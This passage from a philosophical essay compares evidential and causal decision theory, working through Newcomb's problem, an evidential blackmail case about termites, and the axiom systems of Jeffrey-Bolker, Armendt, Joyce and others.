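None of these axioms involves causation. Ranking propositions by desirability satisfies Averaging, whatever the probabilities and utilities, because a weighted average lies between the values averaged. It satisfies Impartiality because the test always depends on the same two probabilities. So the homeowner who pays $1,000 because paying is good news about termites violates none of the axioms.

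If the predictor never errs, the axioms even require the owner to pay. Broome notes that Averaging excludes propositions with probability zero, apart from the contradiction. Once the letter has arrived, "she pays and the house has termites" has probability zero, so the algebra must exclude it. "She pays" is then the same proposition as "she pays and the house is sound", and "she refuses" is the same as "she refuses and the house has termites". She prefers losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000, so she must prefer paying to refusing. The same reasoning requires her to take only one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect.

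With a fallible predictor, all four combinations remain possible. Averaging then places the value of paying between −$1,001,000 and −$1,000, and the value of refusing between −$1,000,000 and $0. These ranges overlap, so averaging alone allows either preference. An owner who refuses can satisfy every axiom if her preferences fit some probabilities on which paying is weak evidence about termites, even if she would report different ones.

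An evidential decision maker can also pay to avoid learning something. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice unless the contestant gives them $1. An evidential decision maker who knows what is in the box takes both boxes, whatever it contains. If she expects to look, she therefore expects the predictor to have left it empty, so she pays the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein consider this less damaging than their prison case, since she is buying protection from a later choice that she now regards as a mistake. The experimenters can still collect the dollar because of how she reasons.

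### Does the two-boxer violate Impartiality?

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that people who refuse to manage the news violate the axioms that news-managers satisfy. By Bolker's theorem, preferences that satisfy the axioms rank acts by desirability. In his view, a rational contestant prefers taking both boxes even though taking one is more desirable, so her preferences must break an axiom. This argument is not quite complete, because the theorem guarantees only that *some* probabilities fit her preferences, and these need not be her real beliefs. Armendt also looks for the particular axiom that fails.

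He could not find a violation using only the acts, forecasts and prizes in the standard story, so he adds one proposition. The contestant may receive $1,000 tomorrow "from out of the blue", with no causal or statistical connection to her choice or the forecast. He stipulates that she considers this windfall much less likely than her taking both boxes. The argument uses four propositions, which I label here with letters of their own:

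| Label | Proposition | Total received |
|---|---|---|
| X | Both boxes taken, one-boxing forecast, no windfall | $1,001,000 |
| Y | One box taken, one-boxing forecast, windfall | $1,001,000 |
| F | Two-boxing forecast | At most $2,000 |
| D | One box taken, one-boxing forecast, no windfall | $1,000,000 |

X and Y are incompatible and equally good, while F is worse than either. Impartiality therefore applies, with F as the first test proposition and D as the second. If the contestant is indifferent in (1), she must be indifferent in (2).

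(1) "X or F" against "Y or F"

(2) "X or D" against "Y or D"

In (2), "X or D" means that one-boxing is forecast and she receives no windfall, whether or not she takes the extra $1,000 in the transparent box. "Y or D" means that one-boxing is forecast and she takes one box, whether or not she receives the windfall. Armendt says she prefers the first, because she is more likely to take both boxes than to receive a windfall. So (2) fails, and if (1) holds, she has violated Impartiality. His only comment on (1) is that he sees "no reason to doubt" it.

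The reason lies in the axiom's purpose. Broome explains that joining two equally good propositions to a third gives equal values only if the two are equally probable. Suppose the contestant is 50% likely to take each option, the predictor is 99% accurate, and the probability of the windfall is 0.1%. Then the probability of X is about 0.5% and that of Y about 0.05%. If she values "or" propositions by averaging, "X or F" is worth about $10,900 and "Y or F" about $2,000, so (1) is false. In (2), the values are $1,000,010 and $1,000,001. She prefers the proposition containing X in both tests, as Impartiality requires. If we raise the probability of the windfall to 1%, X and Y become equally probable, and she is indifferent in both tests.

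Armendt would reply that this calculation uses preferences for news, which he agrees satisfy the axioms, whereas his argument concerns preferences for action. But we then need to know how an agent with such preferences values "X or F", which is not an act she could choose. One natural method extends David Lewis's causal formula to it by holding the probability of each forecast fixed. If the forecast was one-boxing, "X or F" can be true only if X is, and "Y or F" only if Y is, and both are worth $1,001,000. If the forecast was two-boxing, both are worth the same as F. With each forecast 50% likely, each side of (1) comes to about $501,000, and the indifference holds exactly. Both sides of (2) imply a forecast of one-boxing, so their values are still $1,000,010 and $1,000,001, and impartiality fails, as Armendt says.

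Even on this method, his condition on the windfall needs correcting. The relevant probability in (2) is that of her taking both boxes *given a forecast of one-boxing*, which is 1%, not the 50% she begins with. A windfall with a probability of 1% satisfies his condition but produces no violation. Armendt's conclusion therefore holds for agents who apply causal valuation to mixtures of acts and forecasts, with a suitably chosen windfall. Preferring two boxes does not by itself commit an agent to valuing such mixtures that way.

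### Defending the payment

Many evidentialists don't think they need to apologize for their theory's verdict in the letter-writer's case. The owner's house is sound in the worlds where she pays and has termites in the worlds where she refuses. Isaacs and Levinstein criticize evidential decision theory, but they sympathetically explain the thought behind it, which is that to work out how much utility an act would bring, you want to consider only worlds in which you do it.

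The causal reply is that refusing saves $1,000 whether or not the house has termites. Arif Ahmed, the theory's most prominent recent defender, rejects that use of dominance. According to Weirich's (2015) review of his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed accepts dominance only when the states are evidentially independent of the acts. The letter removes that independence. It also rules out a possibility the causal argument relies on, because with an infallible predictor nobody who receives the letter both refuses and has a sound house.

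Ahmed supports this view with a case that has no predictor. Alice believes that her choices are free but determined by the past. She is offered two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet pays her $10 if P is true and costs her $1 if it is false. The second pays her $1 if P is true and costs her $10 if it is false. If she takes the second bet she wins $1, and if she takes the first she loses $1. The first bet is nevertheless $9 better whether P is true or false, so a causal decision maker takes it and loses. Ahmed finds it obvious that Alice should take the second bet. Causal theorists answer that, if P is false, she would have lost $10 by taking the second bet.

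He also disputes Lewis's comparison with the ostrich. Someone who wanted to hide from bad news would take a pill that made them believe everything was fine, and evidential decision theory does not recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still think the theory mismanages the news.

The defence faces a difficulty because the predictor selects who receives letters. Suppose 10,000 owners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, with termites in 1% of the houses in each group. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers with sound houses and collects $9.9 million, and to the 100 refusers with termites and collects nothing. Each group has 100 infested houses, so paying has not improved anybody's house. An evidentialist can accept this and say it gives an owner a reason to become a refuser *before* any letter arrives, but that paying is still better news once she has the letter.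 Many causal theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem, so they are not well placed to criticize this answer. Weirich reports that they concede that someone who foresees the problem may rationally turn himself into a one-boxer before the prediction, while insisting that taking one box is irrational.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* makes a blunter defence, arguing that blackmail is an attack and that attackers can make followers of any theory worse off by targeting them. That is true of someone who simply fines evidential decision makers, but the letter-writer instead relies on his victims to compare two options and choose the one that pays him.

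### Self-knowledge and the tickle defence

Other evidentialists accept that one should take both boxes and argue that their theory, properly applied, recommends this too. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the best-known version of this argument in the early 1980s. In a variant of the smoking lesion problem with a gene in place of the lesion, smoking is harmless but seems to be bad news, because smokers are more likely to have the gene. But if the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", someone who notices the craving already has the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it.

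Not every cause produces a noticeable craving. Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, called a metatickle, which is knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state that C also affects, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. A rational agent acts on her beliefs and desires, so C can affect her act only through them:

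P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so given T, the act is no evidence about C. Since A and S were correlated only through C, it follows that

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

An agent who knows T therefore gets no news about the state from her act. Each act's evidential value then equals its causal value, so she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defended the theory without Eells's original assumption about how common causes work, arguing instead from the nature of rational deliberation.

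This defence does not help the homeowner if the predictor is infallible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidential decision maker pays even with perfect self-knowledge, unless she gives paying a probability of zero. This is because no common cause produces the correlation between termites and payment. The two are independent until she receives the letter, which the predictor sends only when exactly one of them is true. After that, no fact about her psychology can make them independent again. But if the predictor is fallible and she knows herself well enough to tell that it forecast she would pay, she can infer from the letter that the house is sound. Paying then adds no further news, so she can keep her $1,000.

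Neal counts a case as a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing the participant knows, including her own first inclination, should change how accurate she expects the prediction of a given choice to be. He argues that a predictor could meet this condition with real people by using ordinary statistical patterns. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) describes a quantum version of the problem in which, on one interpretation of the physics, the agent cannot know the relevant causes even in principle.

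Even when self-knowledge removes the correlation, the agent may choose badly. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines a cinema-goer who is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal message appears on the screen only when there is popcorn, and that he will go to buy some only if the message influences him. Going would therefore be excellent evidence that there is popcorn, and it has the higher evidential value. As he deliberates, he becomes more confident that he will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. Once he is nearly certain of both, going is no longer evidence of popcorn. The correlation has disappeared, as Eells wanted, but only because the man has convinced himself that there is popcorn. Sobel thinks that the defence looked promising because people had tested it on cases like Newcomb's, where the causally better act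 is better in every state.

### Slips between choice and act

The tickle defence connects states with *choices*, but Jeffrey's formula evaluates *acts*, and people sometimes fail to do what they have chosen. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used this difference to build a counterexample. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does.

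Suppose that self-knowledge has already removed any correlation between the two prisoners' choices. Van Fraassen adds that each prisoner might slip and fail to do what he chose, and that whatever makes one slip probably makes the other slip in the same way. If a prisoner who has chosen to confess learned that he had failed to do so, he would have reason to think the other had failed too, which would mean one year instead of four. Not confessing is therefore still the better news. Knowing his own beliefs and desires cannot remove this correlation, because slips do not come from them. The case persuaded Jeffrey that his proposed repair, choosing only ratifiable acts, did not always work.

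Sobel doubts the case is plausible. A stroke might stop a prisoner from confessing, and a truth drug might make him confess against his will, but it is hard to see why either would happen to both men or to neither. Sobel still counts the case as a counterexample because it is possible.

To keep the tickle defence, Eells and Sober need to restrict what agents believe about their own slips. Armendt calls this restriction symmetric fallibility. As he formulates it, choosing A and slipping into not-A must be as probable as choosing not-A and slipping into A, given the state and the agent's beliefs and desires. The prisoners violate this condition because, if one confesses, the other is much more likely to slip towards confessing than away from it.

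Eells and Sober defend the assumption that a rational agent has symmetric beliefs of this kind. They argue that someone who expects outside forces to bring his act into line with the state, however he deliberates, should not regard himself as facing a problem for rational decision. Armendt accepts this for the extreme case in which deliberation makes no difference, but slips can be lopsided and still rare. Eells and Sober add that a problem becomes less suitable for decision theory to the same degree that slips become lopsided and evidential theory goes wrong. Armendt doubts that suitability comes in degrees like this. Even if it does, he says, the theory still gives wrong answers in problems that are suitable to a considerable degree.

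I find Armendt's objection logically convincing, but the defence still holds for agents who expect to carry out their choices. Huttegger (2023) reaches a similar result in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, using a more careful model of deliberation in which the two theories conflict only when agents expect not to be fully effective. Khan shows that further assumptions are needed to extend this agreement to problems where each act looks worse as the agent leans towards it.

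### Are these decisions at all?

Jeffrey eventually took the more radical position, in *Decision*, that regarding something as a decision means expecting the probabilities of states *given* each act to stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts change. A patient deciding whether to take a medicine can become more or less inclined to take it without revising her view of how well it works. In Newcomb problems, a hidden common cause drives both act and state, so the conditional probabilities shift as the agent learns which way she is inclined.

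Jeffrey works through the smoking case with numbers. Smokers with a bad gene have a 90% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of cancer, while those with the good version have chances of 50% and 1%. A smoker who thinks he is 30% likely to have the bad gene calculates a 9.3% chance of cancer if he continues and 2.5% if he quits, so quitting has the higher desirability. But if he found out which gene he had, continuing would have the higher desirability in either case. Jeffrey concludes that such a smoker is trying to discover how his mind is already made up, more than he is making it up. He compares Newcomb problems to Escher's endless staircase, which makes sense step by step but not as a whole.

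This account fits smokers who have repeatedly failed to quit. It fits Newcomb's problem less well, as Jeffrey partly concedes when he says that "surely you can reach out and take both boxes". The homeowner, too, can either write a cheque or throw the letter away. If her conditional probabilities shift as she deliberates, perhaps she should not rely on her initial ones, but she still has to choose what to do with the letter.

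Broome suggests a more modest reading of the system, as a theory of how good it would be for a proposition to be true. He leaves the question of what to do to another theory. His example is a government deciding whether to expand the money supply when the public can predict its policy. Expansion is better whatever the public expects, since it raises employment if people did not foresee it and avoids a depression if they did. Yet learning that the government was not going to expand would be better news, because the public would probably have expected that and there would be no inflation. On this reading, the homeowner is right to hope that she will turn out to be someone who pays, but the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms don't determine whether she should pay.

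## Axioms for causal decision theory

The Jeffrey-Bolker axioms allow a homeowner to pay for good news about termites because none of them involves causation. Causal decision theorists keep much of Jeffrey's framework but distinguish what the agent can influence from what she cannot. Some build this distinction into the choice of states, and others into the supposition function or the definition of an act. If an axiom on preference forces the agent to respect the distinction, consistency alone protects her from the letter-writer. Otherwise the theorist has to supply it, and the agent's protection depends on her having the right causal beliefs.

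### What the agent holds fixed

Around 1980 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed dividing the facts that matter to a decision into two groups. Each K is a full description of the factors outside the agent's influence, and each C describes factors she may influence. The value of an act, which Skyrms called its K-expectation, is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K & A) × u(C & K & A)],

where the outer sum runs over every K and the inner sum over every C. The inner sum uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so the agent still counts evidence about things she can affect. The outer sum uses the unconditional probabilities P(K), as causal theory requires.

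In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1986) considers a smoker who values a cigarette at 2 and cancer at −1,000, and who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. On Jeffrey's formula, smoking is worth about −738 and refraining about −260. On Skyrms's formula, smoking is worth about −843 if he has the gene and −153 if he does not, while refraining is worth about −845 and −155. Smoking is therefore better by about 2, the value of the cigarette, however probable he thinks the gene is.

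David Lewis's formula, Σ P(K) × u(K & A), agrees with this one if we expand u(K & A) using Skyrms's inner sum. Because each K is now a dependency hypothesis, Lewis's version is convenient when the agent is unsure what her acts would cause. Suppose the homeowner suspects that the letter-writer is an exterminator who will treat the house if she pays. She has three dependency hypotheses: the house is sound whatever she does, it is infested whatever she does, or it is infested unless she pays. If the last has probability k, paying is better by k × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so she should pay if k is more than one in a thousand. In the original story k is zero, so she refuses.

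Neither formula works with every set of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Lewis in which each state is a set of equally good possible worlds. Every act then has the same value, because the states already settle how well things turn out. Ellery Eells objected that Skyrms's agent needs a subtle understanding of influence and causal relevance to find a suitable K-partition, and that the theory had no representation theorem. Both formulas take causal independence as an input, since the theorist or the agent must decide what belongs in K before calculating anything.

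### Armendt's theorem

Armendt set out to answer both complaints. He took most of the mathematics from axioms Peter Fishburn published in 1973 and reinterpreted them to support Skyrms's theory.

As in Jeffrey's system, the agent has preferences among propositions. She also has preferences among lotteries on propositions. Armendt imagines a powerful genie running these lotteries. One might give a 60% chance of the news that it will rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of the news that it will not.

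The main addition is conditional preference, the agent's present preference for P on the hypothesis that Q. This differs from a preference for "P and Q". For example, you are keen to have medical insurance on the hypothesis that you are seriously ill in hospital, but you are not at all keen to be seriously ill in hospital on the hypothesis that you are insured, although the conjunction is the same in both cases.

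Armendt has eleven axioms, which we can group as follows.

- Domain (1–4 and 7): Propositions combine with "and", "or" and "not". The agent has preferences among all lotteries on them, and can compare any two of her preferences, even on different hypotheses. If she has a preference for x on each of two incompatible hypotheses, she also has one on the hypothesis that one or the other is true.
- Lotteries (5 and 6): If an option ranks between two prizes, some lottery on the prizes is exactly as good as the option. Replacing both prizes in an even lottery with equally good ones makes no difference to its value.
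- Averaging over hypotheses (8): If A and B are incompatible, and x is at least as good on A as on B, then x on the hypothesis "A or B" is no better than x on A and no worse than x on B.
- Non-triviality (9): The agent is not indifferent between everything.
- Richness (10 and 11): For any two incompatible hypotheses, something is better on the first and something else is better on the second. For any three, if something is equally good on two of them, then there is something that is equally good on exactly two.

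Fishburn's theorem then supplies a utility function and a single probability function. For any set of hypotheses B that exclude one another and cover all cases,

U(A) = Σ P(B) × U(A on B).

The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique once we choose a zero and a unit. This result is stronger than Bolker's, but Joyce argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that theories of this kind secure uniqueness only by assuming an implausibly rich set of options. For any two events, there must be two prospects of exactly equal value, one depending on the first event and the other on the second. Armendt himself suggests reading the richness assumptions as describing a larger structure into which a rational person's preferences should fit, rather than preferences that she must actually have.

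The verdict in Newcomb's problem depends mainly on the averaging axiom. Suppose a contestant cares only about money and values it in proportion to its amount. On the hypothesis that the opaque box is full, she values taking only that box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,001,000. On the hypothesis that it is empty, she values these options at $0 and $1,000. Now add a ticket that pays $1,000,000 if the opaque box is empty, and consider two lotteries.

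| Even lottery between | Value if the box is full | Value if the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box and the ticket | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes and the ticket | $500,500 | $500,500 |

Each lottery has the same value on both hypotheses, so by averaging it must also have that value unconditionally. The lotteries differ only in that one gives an even chance of taking both boxes and the other an even chance of taking one, so taking both must be worth $1,000 more. An evidential decision maker with the same conditional preferences violates averaging. If she thinks the box is 50% likely to be full, she values one box at $990,000 and the ticket at $500,000. She therefore values the first lottery at $745,000, more than it is worth on either hypothesis.

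### Recognizing a K-partition from preferences

Armendt's equation holds for any set of hypotheses, but it contains conditional preferences. Skyrms's formula contains only the utilities of conjunctions such as "A and K and C". To get from the equation to Skyrms's formula, Armendt considers what happens when the agent adds the hypothesis that she does the act.

Supposing that something is true usually makes little difference to how attractive it is. For example, I prefer a candidate's victory about as strongly on the hypothesis that she wins. But in Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis that I take both boxes makes taking both less attractive, because it suggests that the opaque box is empty. For the homeowner, the hypothesis that she pays makes paying more attractive, because it suggests that her house is sound.

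This effect disappears once the agent supposes a particular K. If she is already supposing that the house has termites, supposing in addition that she pays does not change how she feels about paying. Armendt's condition for a suitable K-partition is that, for every K,

A on the hypothesis K is exactly as good as A on the hypothesis "A and K".

He adds a similar condition on C, which ensures that the descriptions of outcomes include everything the agent cares about. Together, the two conditions are sufficient for Skyrms's formula but not necessary, since an unsuitable partition can give the right values by coincidence. An agent who satisfies the conditions does not need a theory of causation to find her K-partition, which answers Eells's first complaint.

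If the two Ks are termites and no termites, the homeowner gets the usual causal values, and refusing is better by $1,000. Armendt's final statement of the rule requires "A and K" to have positive probability, but "she pays and the house has termites" has probability zero if the predictor never errs. However, his algebra, unlike Bolker's, keeps propositions of probability zero, and the theorem gives probabilities conditional on them. She can therefore still compare paying and refusing on the hypothesis that the house has termites, and she refuses.

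However, no axiom requires an agent to treat the contents of the box as a K. A contestant could instead use the accuracy states, holding fixed whether the forecast is right. Once she supposes that it is right, or that it is wrong, also supposing that she takes both boxes does not change what they are worth to her, so accuracy passes Armendt's test. As in Savage's system, these states lead her to take one box.

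Some of her other preferences look strange. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, then on the hypothesis that the opaque box is full, she values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, as though taking both would probably empty the opaque box. A causal theorist will say that she has mistaken beliefs about the boxes, but she satisfies all eleven axioms. In Armendt's system, an agent's preferences show what she treats as causally independent, but the axioms do not specify what she should treat that way.

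### One theorem and two kinds of supposition

Joyce puts the causal element in the supposition function instead, because he thinks the two theories differ only over what it means to suppose an act.

A supposition function assigns each proposition X a probability on the supposition that C, written P(X ‖ C). Joyce requires three things of it. The new probabilities must obey the laws of probability, C itself must have probability one, and X must be at least as probable on the supposition as "C and X" was before. The value of X on the supposition that C is then

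des(X ‖ C) = Σ [P(w & X ‖ C) / P(X ‖ C)] × des(w),

where w runs over the most specific possibilities. This is Jeffrey's formula with supposed probabilities in place of ordinary ones. The agent should choose an act A for which des(A ‖ A) is highest.

In evidential theory, an agent supposes an act by conditioning on it. For causal theory, Joyce uses imaging, which David Lewis introduced. To image on an act, the agent moves the probability of each world in which she does not do it to the nearest world in which she does. The case of the homeowner and the infallible letter-writer shows the difference. Once the letter has come, she gives probability to only two worlds, one with probability q in which she refuses to pay and has termites, and one with probability 1 − q in which she pays and has none.

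| World | After the letter | Conditioned on paying | Imaged on paying | Imaged on refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays, no termites | 1 − q | 1 | 1 − q | 0 |
| Pays, termites | 0 | 0 | q | 0 |
| Refuses, no termites | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − q |
| Refuses, termites | q | 0 | 0 | q |

Conditioning on paying discards the world with termites. Imaging moves that world's probability, q, to a world where she pays and still has termites, even though she was certain that this world was not actual. Paying is therefore worth −$1,000 under conditioning and −q × $1,000,000 − $1,000 under imaging.

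Joyce's 1999 theorem covers both kinds of supposition, and the 2000 article explains what a rational agent's attitudes must be like on each supposition. Her preferences must satisfy the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, and her comparisons of probability must satisfy separate axioms from Bruno de Finetti and C. Villegas. A revised form of Impartiality links the two. If X is at least as good as Y, but joining X to some better proposition Z lowers Z's value more than joining Y to Z does, she must be at least as confident of X as of Y. Joyce states a theorem that axioms of this kind determine the probabilities uniquely for unconditional attitudes.

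A causal decision maker can therefore satisfy Jeffrey's axioms on every supposition. Armendt found that two-boxers violate Impartiality, but this violation can arise only when we combine values from different suppositions into one ranking. Joyce concludes that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective".

The axioms do not determine the perspective. Imaging leads her to refuse only because we counted "pays, termites" as the nearest paying world to "refuses, termites". Someone could instead count the nearest paying world as one where the letter is still true. Imaging on paying would then put all the probability on a sound house, and she would pay. Joyce holds that beliefs about what acts cause cannot be reduced to conditional probabilities of propositions without causal content. If he is right, the causal input to his theory must come from the agent's causal beliefs, not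 from a ranking of propositions by their news value.

### Learning causal beliefs from interventions

Economists and computer scientists have more recently tried to derive causal beliefs from choices. Their main tool is the intervention, an act that sets a variable's value instead of observing it. They usually draw the agent's causal beliefs as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never lead back to their starting point.

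*Causality* (Schenone 2018) extends Savage's framework by having the agent first choose a policy, Schenone's term for a list of variables to fix and the values to fix them at, and then bet on the remaining variables. In his example, a statistician named Alex bets on the earnings of a Mr. Kane. Learning that Kane earned a college degree may raise Alex's estimate of his income, because it suggests ability, but forcing a degree on Kane might not.

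In this system, education causes earnings if changing the level at which Alex fixes education, with every other variable held fixed, changes how she bets on earnings. Schenone's basic axioms connect causes with evidence. No variable causes itself, even indirectly. Each cause of a variable carries some information about it that its other causes do not. If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent given the causes of both. Schenone proves that, given expected-utility preferences for each policy and some background conditions, these axioms hold if and only if a graph represents the agent's beliefs. The graph is unique, and its arrows match his definition of cause.

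Under the definition, there is no arrow from the contestant's choice to the contents of the opaque box if she would bet the same way on the contents whether she forced herself to take one box or both. But the axioms also allow such an arrow. They apply to bets made under a given policy and don't determine which policy to choose, so we need a further rule, that she should choose the policy with the best expected result. They also require every combination of values to have positive probability, which excludes a predictor who never errs.

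Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, infer an agent's causal beliefs from how often she chooses each act after seeing different datasets, without using preferences over interventions. In their example, a doctor with records of 80 patients is considering a drug that reduces plaque in the brain.

| Patients | Healthy with plaque | Healthy without plaque |
|---|---|---|
| Without tangles | 7 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
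| With tangles | 9 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| All | 16 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

If the doctor thinks that plaque causes tangles (another abnormality in the brain), she compares the totals and expects removing plaque to raise the healthy share from 40% to 50%. If she thinks that tangles come first and affect both plaque and health, she compares patients within each group. Half of all patients have tangles, so she expects removing plaque to lower the healthy share from 50% to 40%. Whether she chooses to remove plaque therefore reveals which graph she uses.

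A homeowner with records of other people who received letters is in a similar position. If she treats termites as a prior factor, like tangles in the second graph, she adjusts for them and refuses to pay. If her graph has an arrow from payment to the state of the house, she pays. Ellis and Thysen intend their model to cover people with mistaken causal beliefs, including the illusion of control, so it allows a graph with this arrow. Their axioms concern consistency between choices. For example, the agent must choose two acts with the same relative frequency whenever she predicts the same effects from them.

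Of these systems, the one in *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) is the closest to causal decision theory. It divides variables into exogenous ones, which factors outside the model determine, and endogenous ones, which the agent can set. Equations specify how the endogenous variables depend on the exogenous variables and on one another. The agent has preferences among interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow $1,000,000".

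Their test for causal belief is ingenious. Suppose that in some situation the agent is indifferent between setting Y and setting Y while also setting Z to z. Then she acts as if setting Y would leave Z at z, since forcing Z to z adds nothing. In the homeowner's case, imagine that someone could also force her house to have termites. If the house already has them, and she is indifferent between paying and paying while termites are forced on the house, she evidently does not think that paying would remove them.

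The five axioms in *Subjective Causality* are as follows.

- Cancellation: If two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions, equally often, in every situation, the agent cannot prefer the actions in one list overall.
- Model uniqueness: She has no uncertainty about the equations, only about the exogenous variables.
- Definiteness: After any intervention, every other variable has some value.
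- Centeredness: Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- Recursivity: No chain of effects leads back to its starting point.

An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if she maximizes expected utility for some causal model, probability function and utility function. The model is unique, apart from situations she treats as impossible, if the value in the definiteness axiom is always unique. That value is not unique when she doesn't care which of two values a variable takes. The settings of the exogenous variables serve as Savage's states, and the same probability function applies to all actions.

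So if the forecast is exogenous, the contestant takes both boxes. But a modeller could make it endogenous by adding an equation that makes the forecast match her choice unless an exogenous error occurs. If that error has a 1% probability, taking one box again has the higher value. The recursivity axiom allows this model because it forbids causal circles but not effects that precede their causes.

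### The same step in both problems

These systems differ in what carries causal independence and in where it comes from.

| System | What carries causal independence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms and Lewis | The choice of K | Supplied from outside |
| Armendt | Indifference to adding the act as a hypothesis, once K is supposed | The agent's conditional preferences, though no axiom requires it for a particular K |
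| Joyce | The supposition function | Supplied from outside |
| Schenone | Bets that do not change when the agent fixes a variable | Preferences, with intervention as a primitive |
| Ellis and Thysen | The causal graph | Inferred from choices, with the formula for interventions assumed |
| Halpern and Piermont | Exogenous variables and equations | The modeller chooses the exogenous variables, and preferences reveal the equations |

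Once an agent treats the box or the house as beyond her influence, the rest of the calculation is the same in all of them, if we add to Schenone's axioms the rule for choosing a policy. She gives each K the same probability whichever act she is considering, so the difference in value between two acts is

U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(K) × [u(A & K) − u(B & K)].

The bracket is $1,000 for every K, both when we compare taking both boxes with taking one and when we compare refusing with paying, so the difference is also $1,000. None of these systems has an axiom that could block this step for the boxes but allow it for the letter.

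The two verdicts are also equally sensitive to doubts about causation. The homeowner should pay if she thinks there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that paying would save an infested house. By the same arithmetic, the contestant should take one box if she thinks there is more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the opaque box is full only if she takes it alone. Many real people would not be 99.9% certain that a nearly perfect predictor involves no strange causation, so their taking one box is weak evidence that they reject causal decision theory.

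### The case for taking both boxes

Causal theorists think the same reasoning is sound both for refusing the letter-writer and for two-boxing. Someone who refuses to pay the letter-writer because paying cannot remove termites accepts that an act's value as a sign is no reason to pay for it. A contestant who leaves $1,000 behind also pays for a sign, since her choice cannot put money in the other box. Armendt, following Gibbard and Harper, describes this as knowingly producing evidence for a desired state, at significant cost, without doing anything to bring it about.

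They also deny that the argument depends on science fiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard, Harper and Lewis all found the same structure in the dilemma of two prisoners who think alike. One prisoner's silence is good evidence that the other will stay silent, but it cannot affect what he does.

Howard Sobel rejects the reply, often made by one-boxers, that an infallible predictor reduces the choice to $1,000,000 or $1,000. An agent who takes one box is certain to get $1,000,000, but she would have got $1,001,000 if she had taken both. Certainty about the forecast affects what she can infer from her choice but not what her choice would cause. A homeowner who refuses to pay an infallible letter-writer relies on the same distinction, because she has to consider what would happen if she paid and still had termites.

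Other arguments do not start from either case. The encyclopedia reports a result by Bacon that only causal decision theory maximizes the expectation of an act's actual value. This will persuade only those who agree that expected actual value should guide action. The encyclopedia also reports a result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Nielsen's result bears on the evidential decision maker who pays $1 to avoid learning what is in the opaque box. A causal decision maker would take both boxes whatever she learned, so she has no reason to pay.

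Critics often object that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has arranged to reward an irrational choice. This answer is consistent with their concession that it can be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction, though it sounds like special pleading. They evaluate the choice itself given the agent's actual situation and set aside whether she prepared for it well.

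The concession does expose a difference between the two problems. Before any forecast, the homeowner does best to become someone who refuses, and causal theory still favours refusing when the letter comes. The contestant does best before the forecast to become someone who takes one box, but causal theory favours taking both once the boxes are in front of her. Causal theorists consider the two verdicts about the contestant coherent, because she can affect what is in the box only before the forecast.

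## Bets that take money from causal decision makers

A causal decision maker refuses the letter-writer because she gives each state the same probability whichever act she is considering. A predictor who knows she reasons this way can profit by putting money wherever she will not look.

### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller offering two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him to leave. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no way to randomize his choice that she cannot predict.

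| Seller's forecast | Box 1 contains | Box 2 contains |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities, before he chooses, for these three forecasts. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. The buyer therefore values at least one box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it for $1. Declining would gain him nothing, so he buys a box.

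But whichever box he buys is empty three times in four. It contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so he loses $0.25 per purchase to the seller. An evidential decision maker does this calculation before choosing and declines to buy. The causal buyer accepts the result as soon as he has paid, because his purchase is evidence that the box is empty.

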